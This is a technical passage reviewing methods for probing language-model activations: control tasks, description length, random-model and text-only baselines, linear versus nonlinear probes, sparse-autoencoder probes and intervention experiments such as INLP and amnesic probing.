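| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
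|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags, so its advantage on the real task could easily come from memorisation. The number of weights doesn't fully explain how much a probe memorises. Not counting bias terms, a linear probe on ELMo's 1,024 coordinates needs 46,080 weights and the small MLP only 10,690, yet the small MLP memorised more. Restricting the probe family, as Lee and Kondor do, doesn't prevent memorisation, since even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right.

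High accuracy on a control task shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. To look for signs that it had, Hewitt and Liang examined the probes' errors. The MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and the linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the MLP detected separately that a word was a proper noun and that it looked plural, then combined the two itself.

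Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain the probe's slightly higher accuracy there.

### What later work kept and changed

Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after testing a method that replaces the separate classifier with a trained prompt. The method got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap, called selectivity, would rank it as the worst method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A word's random tag depends on which word it is, and the model represents that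 information, so accuracy on the control task reflects the model as well as the probe.

For the same reason, selectivity can be negative even when a probe does find a property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative throughout for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and for its distance from the word it depends on. Reading off the word's identity was easier than working out either property. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily during training, so the activations were becoming more informative about them.

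High selectivity can also be misleading, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. For example, a probe that labels words ending in "-ly" as adverbs would be selective even though it detects only spelling. The rule helps predict real tags, including those of words the probe has never seen, but is useless for random ones.

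More recent experiments keep the subtraction but assign the random labels according to what the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by learning positions. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small tasks such as tracking nested brackets, shuffles entire sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes' accuracy was within 0.003 of what position alone allows, while almost all the real probes came close to 1.

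Shuffling labels example by example is a much weaker test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes that sorted retrieved evidence into three classes had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models, which fell to about 0.33, or chance, after shuffling. But no probe can predict shuffled labels on new data, no matter how much it memorises. A result at chance therefore rules out some evaluation errors, such as test labels leaking into the training data, but it doesn't rule out that the probe learned a dictionary.

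The distinction matters for powerful probes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions while the model is still reasoning. A probe that uses attention to combine many tokens was right 87.98% of the time, against 31.85% for a linear probe. The same attention probe did no better than chance after training on random labels, and the paper concludes that the probe reads out information and does not compute the answer. But a probe cannot learn to answer questions from random labels. A better test would be to train the same probe with real labels on a model that cannot answer the questions.

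### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore proposes measuring how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurate the probe becomes. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels and no probe, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so they must train one along the way.

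In the online code, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on them, with the same random seed, and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all $n$ labels. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Compression is the uncoded length, $n\log_2 K$, divided by $L$.

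For example, 1,000 binary labels take 1,000 bits to send uncoded. Alice sends the first 100 labels in 100 bits. As the probe improves, the next 100 take 0.5 bits each, the following 300 take 0.2 bits each, and the last 500 take 0.08 bits each. The total is $100 + 50 + 60 + 40 = 250$ bits, a compression of 4. If the labels were harder to learn, the two middle blocks might take 0.95 and 0.6 bits per label. The total would then be 415 bits and the compression 2.4, even if the last block still took 40 bits. The probe's accuracy on the last block could be the same in both cases.

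Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random tags on ELMo. Its lowest layer gives each word the same vector in every context, which is enough to predict random tags but not real tags that depend on the sentence. An MLP was therefore more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer represents arbitrary labels better than parts of speech. But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. It was shorter for the real tags with all ten probe designs, while accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them.

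A second version of the code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. Starting with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. This means researchers don't have to choose the probe's size themselves, whereas Hewitt and Liang chose it by hand.

A short description length does not show that the model contributed anything, because a classifier given only the text can also compress labels. Compression also depends on the size of the dataset, since the bits needed to learn the task are spread over more labels in a larger one. An ordinary learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, provides much of the same information. When Wang, Mallinar and colleagues cut the training data for a part-of-speech probe on the smaller Pythia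 model to 1/64 of its original size, typical accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.72.

### Randomly initialised models

Another control trains the same probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights. The probe's accuracy on that model cannot result from training those weights, yet it can still be high for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output was 96.3% accurate, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

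Voita and Titov found a larger gap when they measured description length. Compression was 24.5 for ELMo's word vectors alone, 38.5 with random layers on top, and 58.8 for the trained first layer. Random layers help because they mix in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use much as it uses the random features in the previous section. Both experiments kept the trained word vectors, so they tested only the layers above.

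Probes on random models do much worse when the label depends on how the parts of a statement combine. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to tell true statements about classes of animals from false ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on a randomly initialised Llama 3.1 8B, and all four reached 1.0 on the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for small groups of coordinates that detect a concept, reports a smaller gap. Three untrained models with 4 to 7 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.68, while their trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which random layers partly preserve.

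A probe on a trained model should therefore beat the same probe on a random model, not just chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this case by analogy with a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. In the paper's equivalent, a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends comparing the trained model's result with results from many random networks. If the trained model beats all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

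Researchers can also randomise only some layers, use a checkpoint from early in training, or rotate the activations at random. These controls test different claims. For example, a rotation makes no difference to a linear probe, so it tests only claims about individual coordinates.

A different trained model can also serve as a baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model to predict whether its response to a prompt would go off track. Balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally, reached 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on an unrelated 1-billion-parameter model that had not produced the responses. Much of the signal therefore came from the prompts, some of which were more ambiguous than others. The remaining gap could reflect something specific to the larger model, or just a more detailed representation of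 the same prompts.

### Text-only baselines

The most direct way to find out how well a label can be predicted from the text alone is to train a classifier on the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out data from the same datasets. A simple naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

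Similar accuracy does not prove that the probes used the same cues, so the team also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests while keeping their form. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

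These results are strong evidence about the probes but weaker evidence about the models. The harmful and harmless training examples came from different datasets with different styles, so a probe could separate them without using harmfulness. The activations might still represent harmfulness in a direction that the probe didn't learn because it wasn't needed to separate the training examples.

A baseline that uses only one word can be highly accurate. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict if the next verb should be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer was 66.9% accurate, and guessing from the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate, probably because every sentence contained a distracting noun, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", whose number is the opposite of the verb's. A probe could therefore reach 85% accuracy on these sentences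 without any information about their subjects.

### Probes and misleading wording

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines text-only baselines with a test designed to make them fail. Its probes predict three things about a request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as a booking does. Joint accuracy counts a request as correct only if all three predictions are right. The probes, trained on the same 1,600 requests as the baselines, read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer.

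The second test contains 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the questions. One asks how many USB-C cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, after stating that it lists 44. The title suggests a live inventory lookup, but the request already contains the answer. Joint accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Ordinary test (920 requests) | Misleading wording (220 requests) |
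|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Bag-of-words (words and word pairs) | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| Words, word pairs and character fragments | 85.98 | 35.91 |
| Embeddings from E5, a separate sentence model | 84.13 | 37.27 |

The probes clearly use information that the baselines miss. Their lead over bag-of-words grew from 10.8 points on the ordinary test to 21.8 on the misleading one, where probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62%. But the probes' error rate also rose, from 6% to 40%. Bag-of-words made 2.8 times as many errors as the probes on the ordinary test and only 1.6 times as many on the misleading one. The 94% score overstates how well the probes identify what a request needs when its wording suggests something else.

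Misleading cues reduced the probes' accuracy more on some questions than on others. When the cues were about whether the agent would change something, the probes still answered that question correctly 97% of the time. The labels for this question follow the verbs in the request, so the wording remains a good guide. Accuracy fell from 97% on the ordinary test to 73% when the cues were about outside information, and from 97% to 67% when they were about processing.

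The drop has several possible causes. The probes may have learned to rely on cues that usually match the label, even though the activations also contain the right answer. The activations may instead represent the wrong answer because the model misinterpreted the request. The misleading requests, which GPT-5 wrote and Claude Sonnet 5 screened, may also differ from the training data in other ways. Adding misleading requests to the training data and testing on new ones would help separate these explanations. If performance largely recovered, that would suggest the drop came from the probe or its training data, not the model.

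The paper's title refers to another comparison, between the probes and the model's own answers. Choo and colleagues gave Llama four examples and asked it to classify the ordinary requests itself, and its joint accuracy was only 68.04%. They conclude that the labels are easier to recover from the activations than from the model's answers. However, a bag-of-words classifier with no access to activations was also more accurate than the model's answers, by 15 points. Part of the gap may therefore come from the 1,600 labelled examples, from which a classifier can learn the conventions behind the labels.

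### Choosing a control

Someone building a monitor may not care whether the probe reads information already in the model or learns the task itself, as long as the monitor performs well on new data and beats a text classifier that uses less compute. A claim about what the model represents needs more of the controls below. None of them shows that the model uses the property, because showing that requires an intervention.

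| Doubt | Control | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised a label for each word or position | Random labels for each word or position | Cues that many words share, such as endings |
| Test labels leaked into the training data | Labels shuffled example by example | Memorised words, and tasks the probe learned to solve itself |
| The probe needed a lot of data or a large network to find the property | Description length or a learning curve | Whether the text alone would do as well |
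| The architecture makes the property decodable without training | The same model with random weights | Whether training added more than better word features |
| The text gives the answer away | Word counts, or a probe on an unrelated model | Subtler textual cues that the baseline misses |
| The probe follows wording instead of meaning | Texts with misleading or altered wording | Other shortcuts that the altered texts preserve |

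## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on the same activations

A linear probe and an MLP probe trained on the same activations and labels often have almost the same score. When the MLP scores higher, the model may store the property along a curve, or the label may be a complicated function of something the model stores in a simple form. The MLP may also have used its extra capacity to learn the task itself, which is the problem selectivity was designed to detect. Too little data can also distort the comparison, usually to the MLP's disadvantage. Studies of grammar, a board game and the days of the week show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart.

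### Syntax as a squared distance

Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but the chef was out of food, so a single edge links "chef" to "was". "Store" is four edges from "was", by way of "to", "ran" and "chef".

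Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations contain whole trees of this kind. For two words with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, their structural probe computes

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

The matrix $B$ is the same for every sentence. Training adjusts it to minimise the absolute difference between this number and the number of edges between the two words, over all pairs of words in each sentence.

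No linear probe can predict the distances between words. Suppose the predicted distance were a weighted sum, $u\cdot h_i + v\cdot h_j + c$. A word is at distance zero from itself, so $(u+v)\cdot h + c = 0$ for every word. Adding the distance from $i$ to $j$ and the distance from $j$ to $i$ then gives zero, so they cannot both be positive. The structural probe avoids this by applying a linear transformation and then squaring, so its output contains products of coordinates.

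Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fitted much better than plain ones, but left the reason as an open question. Reif and colleagues gave a geometric explanation later in 2019. In the example, "chef" has the neighbours "the", "ran" and "was", each one edge from "chef" and two edges from one another. With plain distances, "chef" would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of neighbours, which is impossible for three different points. With squared distances, "chef" can sit at $(0,0,0)$ and its neighbours at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The squared distance from each neighbour is then 1 to "chef" and 2 to each other neighbour. Any tree fits in the same way if each edge has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

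Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree by connecting all the words so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible. The trees contained 82.5% of the correct edges using the best layer of BERT-large and 77.0% using ELMo's first layer. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%, and an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 59.8%. A second probe used the squared length of $Bh$ to predict a word's depth in the tree. It found the root 90.1% of the time on BERT-large and 64.4% of the time on the untrained layer. Giving $B$ more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the trees, although the activations had 768 or 1,024 coordinates. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses a 64-row version on current language models.

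These results show that the trees are approximately present in a particular geometric form. They do not measure all that can be learned about syntax from the activations, and Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep neural network would parse better. When *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser, the probe did better only on the correlation between predicted and true distances, a metric the paper questions. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) also points out that distances were designed to capture the presence of each grammatical relation, but not its type and direction.

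### A nonlinear probe with no extra parameters

The obvious objection to comparing a linear probe with an MLP is that the MLP has far more parameters. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, removed this difference by keeping the matrix $B$ and changing only the formula for distance. Their best version used a radial basis function:

$$d_{\mathrm{rbf}}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

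For nearby words, the new formula behaves like the original squared distance, but it levels off at 2 for words that are far apart. On a multilingual version of BERT, the probe using this formula recovered between 2.6 and 8.4 percentage points more edges than the original probe in all six languages tested, including English, Korean and Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information nonlinearly. They suggest that the new formula helps because it resembles the one BERT's attention uses to compare words.

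However, their result doesn't require a nonlinear encoding. For a given $B$, the new distance increases whenever the old one does, so both rank the pairs of words in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on that order, so the original probe would produce the same trees if it used the $B$ that the new probe learned. The gain must therefore come from learning a $B$ that is better for recovering trees. White and colleagues note that the new formula makes training concentrate on nearby words, which matter most for placing edges. The correlation with true distances, which also counts distant pairs, fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

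### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on millions of randomly generated games. The model learned to predict legal next moves from the list of moves so far, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

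Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. MLP probes got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained model and about 26% wrong on an untrained copy. Because the MLPs did so much worse on the untrained copy, they were probably not computing the board from the moves by themselves. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

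To test whether the model used this representation, they changed the activation by gradient descent until the MLP probe classified one square as a different colour. They then ran the rest of the model and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

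Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. With these labels, linear probes on the same model were about 99% accurate in the later layers. They also used a simpler intervention, changing a disc's owner by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activation. The model's predictions followed the edited board about as well as they had with gradient descent.

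The original labels had created another case of the earlier four-point problem. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The disc is black when $mt = +1$:

| | Black's turn ($t=+1$) | White's turn ($t=-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine ($m=+1$) | black | white |
| Yours ($m=-1$) | white | black |

If the activations store $m$ and $t$ in separate directions, a linear probe can't tell black from white, but it can still recognise empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colours of the rest would be wrong about a quarter of the time. This is close to the error Li and colleagues found.

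The relative labels also fit the task better. Describing discs as "mine" and "yours" makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so the model needs to learn only one version of it. The MLP probe had correctly shown that the colours were decodable, but it was a mistake to infer from the gap between the linear and MLP probes that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

### Circles for days and months

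Some properties still need more than one direction after relabelling. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need two or more dimensions. They found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lay around a circle in calendar order.

An idealised circle shows what different probes would make of this. Number the days from Monday, $k = 0$, to Sunday, $k = 6$, and place each at

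$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

These two coordinates determine the day exactly, but a linear probe for the number $k$ can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.66 if all days are equally common, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the highest and lowest numbers. For twelve months the limit is 0.63. An MLP could reach 1 in both cases, so a researcher who used only these labels would see a large gap between the linear probe and the MLP.

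Some other labels produce no gap on the same activations. A linear classifier with one score per day identifies every day correctly, because a straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the rest. A linear probe for weekends also works, since Saturday and Sunday are adjacent. Two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover the whole circle. A linear probe for whether $k$ is odd or even fails, however, because the two classes alternate around most of the circle.

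Engels and colleagues used this last kind of target in their interventions. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", fitted a linear map from the activations to the circle, and moved the activation to the point for a different day. The models' answers shifted towards the correct answers for the new day. This is evidence that the models use the circle, at least for this kind of arithmetic. It also complicates the linear representation hypothesis, since no single direction represents "later in the week".

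### Predicting a model's own failures

Recent comparisons often involve properties with no known geometry. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem. The probes read the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model generated anything. The linear probe and the MLP with 256 hidden units each used the layer and token position that worked best on validation data.

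In one set of tests, the label was whether the model succeeded under a fixed procedure, such as taking the most common of five sampled answers. The linear probe had the higher AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and procedure, and the two tied in one. The largest difference in the MLP's favour came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. A second set of tests asked the probes to predict the share of sampled answers that would be correct, and measured how well they ranked the problems. The results for GPT-OSS-20B were:

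| Reasoning effort | Success, linear (AUROC) | Success, MLP (AUROC) | Success rate, linear (rank correlation) | Success rate, MLP (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes the representation, leaving the signal present but less linearly separable, though they acknowledge that the success-rate results point the other way. The reasoning also cannot have changed the activations the probes read, because those come from before it starts. Only the effort setting the model receives and the outcomes the probes must predict differ between effort levels.

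The gap of 0.12 at high effort may be mostly noise. Each AUROC for mathematics is an average over three test sets, and one of them, the 2025 edition of the American competition AIME, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 93.3% of these, which leaves two failures. Moving one failure from the bottom of a probe's ranking to the top would change the AUROC on AIME by 0.5 and the three-way average by 0.17, so one problem could account for the entire gap. The results also vary for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, where the MLP was ahead by 0.07 when the model gave a single answer and behind by 0.08 when it took the most common of five answers.

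The MLP's poor results on success rates cannot come from the activations, because an MLP can reproduce any linear probe exactly with two hidden units:

$$w\cdot h + b = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot h - b)$$

With unlimited data and perfect training, an MLP would never do worse than a linear probe. If it does, the data or the training was inadequate. The success-rate MLP scored 0.11, lower than a linear model that used only word counts (0.25). The success-rate probes had only 640 training examples, while an MLP of this size has over 700,000 weights on GPT-OSS-20B. The labels were also noisy, since each rate came from just five answers. When the same probes predicted how difficult human students found the same problems, using labels from large-scale student data, the MLP scored only slightly lower than the linear probe at high effort (0.80 against 0.83).

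### When both probes succeed

A comparison is also uninformative if the task is too easy. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B's activations to identify the spatial relation in sentences such as "The book is above the mug". The linear probe was 100% accurate at all three layers tested, and the MLP was 100%, 100% and 97% accurate. They conclude that the model encodes spatial relations linearly.

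But each sentence names the relation, and the test used the same six relations with new objects, so a probe could get every sentence right by detecting words like "above". The result shows that the relation is linearly decodable, but because both probes scored at the ceiling, it doesn't show whether the model also represents the objects' positions nonlinearly. Tehenan and colleagues offer other evidence for a spatial structure. For example, after projection onto a few leading components, the activation for "above and left" points in roughly the same direction as the sum of the activations for "above" and "left". In the full activation space the match is much looser, with angles of around 66 degrees.

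A viewer's orientation after a series of turns is harder to probe for, because the text never states it. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave language models text describing a viewer's turns of 0 to 360 degrees in a room and the objects visible after each one. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were much less accurate for the direction the viewer ended up facing. In preliminary experiments, MLP probes led to the same conclusions. That result makes it less likely that the linear probes missed an orientation stored in a slightly more complicated form, though an MLP trained on limited data could miss it too.

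### Sparse-autoencoder probes

One way to give a probe nonlinear features without needing more labels is to learn the features beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In a common design, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

where $z$ has many more coordinates than $h$, most of them zero for any one activation, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Researchers train it on large amounts of ordinary text. An SAE probe is then a linear probe on $z$, often restricted to the few coordinates that differ most between the classes:

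$$s = v\cdot z + c$$

As a function of the original activation, this probe has the form of an MLP whose first layer was trained on unlabelled text. Only $v$ and $c$ depend on the labelled examples. If the dictionary contains a coordinate for the property, a few labelled examples should be enough to find it. SAE probes should therefore help most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with other methods on 113 classification datasets. The other methods included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and MLPs on the original activations. Besides ordinary conditions, they tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes were best on some datasets, but when many methods are compared, one can come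 out best by chance. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose a method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement on the test data in any of the conditions.

On some datasets, SAE probes that combined features from every token beat baselines that read only the last token. Most of this advantage disappeared once the baselines could also combine tokens, through attention. A good score from an SAE probe therefore needs to be compared with the score of a logistic regression on the same tokens. An SAE dictionary can still be useful for exploring what a model represents, even if a probe on the original activations classifies just as well.

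### Interpreting a gap

Researchers should check that a gap between the probes' scores is real before explaining it. Resampling the test examples shows how much each score depends on a few of them, and would have exposed the influence of the two AIME failures. Training each probe from several random starting points shows how much its score varies between runs. Researchers should also give both probes the same tokens and tune them equally carefully.

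Learning curves test whether there is too little data. If the linear probe's score has levelled off while the MLP's is still rising, the gap at the current dataset size is weak evidence about the activations, and a larger dataset may reverse it. A large difference between training and test scores is also a warning sign. Lee and Kondor saw one in their experiment on subject-verb agreement. A probe with every product of its inputs did worse than a probe with just one product, although the larger probe can represent everything the smaller one can.

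If an MLP probe beats a linear probe because it has learned the task itself, it should also beat it on an untrained copy of the model or on the input embeddings. In Othello, the MLP's advantage almost disappeared on the untrained network. Matching the number of parameters is a weaker check, because two probes with equally many parameters can still have training objectives that reward different things, as the structural probes show.

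A mismatched label often involves a second property that reverses the meaning of the first, such as whose turn it is in a board game. To test for such a property, researchers can split the data by it and fit a linear probe to each part. A linear probe for colour should succeed on Black's turns, where "black" and "mine" are the same label, and on White's turns, with its weights reversed. But a curved encoding can also look linear within a small part of the data, so the decisive test is whether a single linear probe for the new label works on all the data. This test requires guessing the right label, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

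Evidence for a curved encoding should include the shape of the curve. For months, a researcher could fit a linear map from the activations to the cosine and sine of each month's angle on a circle, using eleven months, and check whether the twelfth lands between its neighbours. A probe that had only memorised eleven positions would not be expected to place it there. Even if the test succeeds, "nonlinear" describes how the activations relate to a particular label, since the month's number is a nonlinear function of the activations even though its position on the circle is a linear one. Which description fits the model better depends on what later layers compute from the activations, and comparing probe scores does not show this.

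## Intervention experiments: does the model use what the probe finds

A property can be decodable from a model's activations without affecting anything the model does. For example, an activation might have one coordinate for the tense of a sentence and another for its topic, in a model whose later layers all multiply the tense coordinate by zero. A probe could read the tense perfectly, but changing that coordinate would not affect the model's output. A probe's score depends only on the activations and the labels, so it cannot show whether the model uses the property. To test this, researchers change the activations, run the rest of the model and compare the outputs. They can remove a property or replace its value with another, as in the experiments on Othello-GPT.

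### Removing a property by projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the property. It then deletes the part of each activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Now $w\cdot h' = 0$ for every activation, so the classifier gives them all the same score. The vectors that $w$ maps to zero make up its nullspace, which gives the method its name. INLP trains a new classifier on the projected activations, projects again, and stops when no new classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

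The earlier example of true and false statements shows why one round of INLP is rarely enough. The activation was $(t+f,\ f)$, with $t = \pm1$ for truth and $f$ for an unrelated feature, and the best classifier had weights $(1,-1)$. Projecting out this direction moves the activation of a true statement with $f = 0.4$ from $(1.4, 0.4)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$, and that of a false one from $(-0.6, 0.4)$ to $(-0.1, -0.1)$. In general, both coordinates become $f + t/2$, which is still higher on average for true statements, so a second classifier with weights $(1,1)$ can partly separate them. Projecting out $(1,1)$ as well leaves $(0,0)$ for every statement, which removes $f$ along with truth.

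Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. They used the 7,500 words with the strongest male associations, the 7,500 with the strongest female associations, and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds. An MLP still reached 85.0% on the projected vectors, because INLP removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

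### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from the final layer's activations, passed the result to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured the change in accuracy. Any large edit can damage a model, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The other results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

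| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
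| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal ($p = 0.87$), and people often distrust probes because of this result. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation and their raw accuracies are hard to compare. For example, a probe for named entities can score 86.1% by labeling almost everything "not a name". Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label raises the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77. Ranking the properties by this loss also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, and Elazar and colleagues warn against using their results to rank properties by importance.

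The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. A probe detected them well above the baseline, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. This holds only for the final layer, though, and BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by then. The words to be predicted were also visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

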